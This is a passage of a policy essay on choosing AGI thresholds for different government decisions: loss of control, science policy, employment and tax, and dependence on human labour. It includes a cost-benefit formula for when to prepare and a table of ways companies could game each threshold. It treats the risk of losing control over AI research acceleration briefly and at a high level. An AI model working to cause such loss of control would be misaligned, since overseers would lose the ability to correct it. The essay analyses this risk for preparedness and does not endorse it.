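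The 50 per cent trigger would need a clearer definition before anyone could write it into law, because it could refer to half of researchers' time or half of their tasks. If AI instantly did tasks that used to take half of researchers' time, and people did the rest at the old speed, the work would go twice as fast. But if AI did half of the tasks on a list, and those tasks used to take only a tenth of the time, the work would go only about 11 per cent faster.

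### Matching the threshold to the decision

RAND has held exercises in which participants' advice varied with their definition of AGI. This makes sense because someone who pictures an AI that does AI research will think about security at a few laboratories, while someone who pictures robots doing every job will think about how people will pay their rent. Governments have to deal with both problems, but they can use a different threshold for each.

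| Purpose | Most suitable threshold | Warning time | Who can verify it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss of control and protecting security | AI research, with acceleration as an earlier signal | Possibly only months before much broader abilities | The company, or evaluators it lets in | Choose a flattering baseline, or keep a few people nominally in charge |
| Science policy | Non-embodied science | Longer in medicine, because trials take years | Other scientists, quickly for proofs and slowly for experiments | Pick easy problems, or present old results as new |
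| Employment and tax | Cognitive work, measured by what employers actually use | Short if governments wait for employment figures | Statistical agencies and tax authorities | Keep one employee to sign off work that AI does |
| Reducing dependence on human labour safely | All work, measured by how many people essential industries need | Long, if governments start counting early | Inspectors with access to factories and power stations | Keep idle staff on the payroll, or show robots that work only in demonstrations |

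How early to act depends on the costs of being early or late. Let p be the probability that AI reaches a threshold by a certain date, E the cost of having prepared if it doesn't, and L the cost of not having prepared if it does. Preparing by that date is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × E, which means p > E / (E + L)

A government should be ready by the date when the probability of AGI reaches 10 per cent if being late is nine times as bad as being early, but it can wait until 50 per cent if the two are equally bad. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, those dates were 2027 and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, so two ministries that accept the same forecast could be right to act 20 years apart.

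The case for acting early is clearest for loss of control, because people might not get a second chance. Acting too early would delay useful products and could let a less careful competitor take the lead. But a company or government that waited until AI could do *all* AI research would have very little time to act if the faster forecasts are right. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. For loss of control, a threshold based on acceleration, like Anthropic's, is more useful than one based on full automation, even though it is harder to measure exactly. For weapons, tests of specific abilities are better than either threshold.

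In science policy, the risks of preparing too early and too late are more evenly balanced. A government that prepared too early might pay for automated laboratories that had little to do, while one that prepared too late would have promising drugs waiting for trials. A government also needs to be sure that a discovery is real. Huxiu reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematics problems. The mathematician who maintains the list of problems pointed out that the model had only found solutions in existing papers, and OpenAI deleted the post. When the company announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it included proofs that a computer could check. A science ministry could require such proofs for any claim in mathematics, but for a new drug it would have to wait for other laboratories to repeat the experiments.

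For employment and tax, what AI can do matters less than what employers use it for. METR lists adoption rates, the speed of progress and regulatory barriers among the factors that will determine whether AGI lowers wages. The evidence so far is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that use AI heavily were more likely to add staff, but it also reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than expected. A tax on automation could discourage useful tools if it came too early, but if it came too late, the state might lose revenue from taxes on wages just as more people needed its support. Governments can change tax rates fairly quickly, so waiting for evidence makes more sense with tax than with loss of control.

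One possible trigger for such policies is the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which Fletcher and Vu Khan describe. An AI passes the test for a particular job if an employer would hire it without knowing that it was an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI could pass for 50 per cent of jobs, weighted by money. If the weights are wages, an AI without a body could take every American job that people can do entirely from home and still fall short, because those jobs account for only 46 per cent of wages by Dingel and Neiman's upper estimate. A government that waited for 50 per cent before helping office workers would therefore act much too late.

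The broadest threshold is the right one for judging how long society's need for human workers will protect people's interests. Waiting to prepare until AI and robots do every job would be a mistake, because people would lose much of their bargaining power before then. A government could start at little cost by counting the people needed to keep AI systems running, a figure Cotra would like to see. Stronger measures, such as requiring human staff at power stations, would cost more, and the trend in that figure would help the government judge when they were worth the expense.
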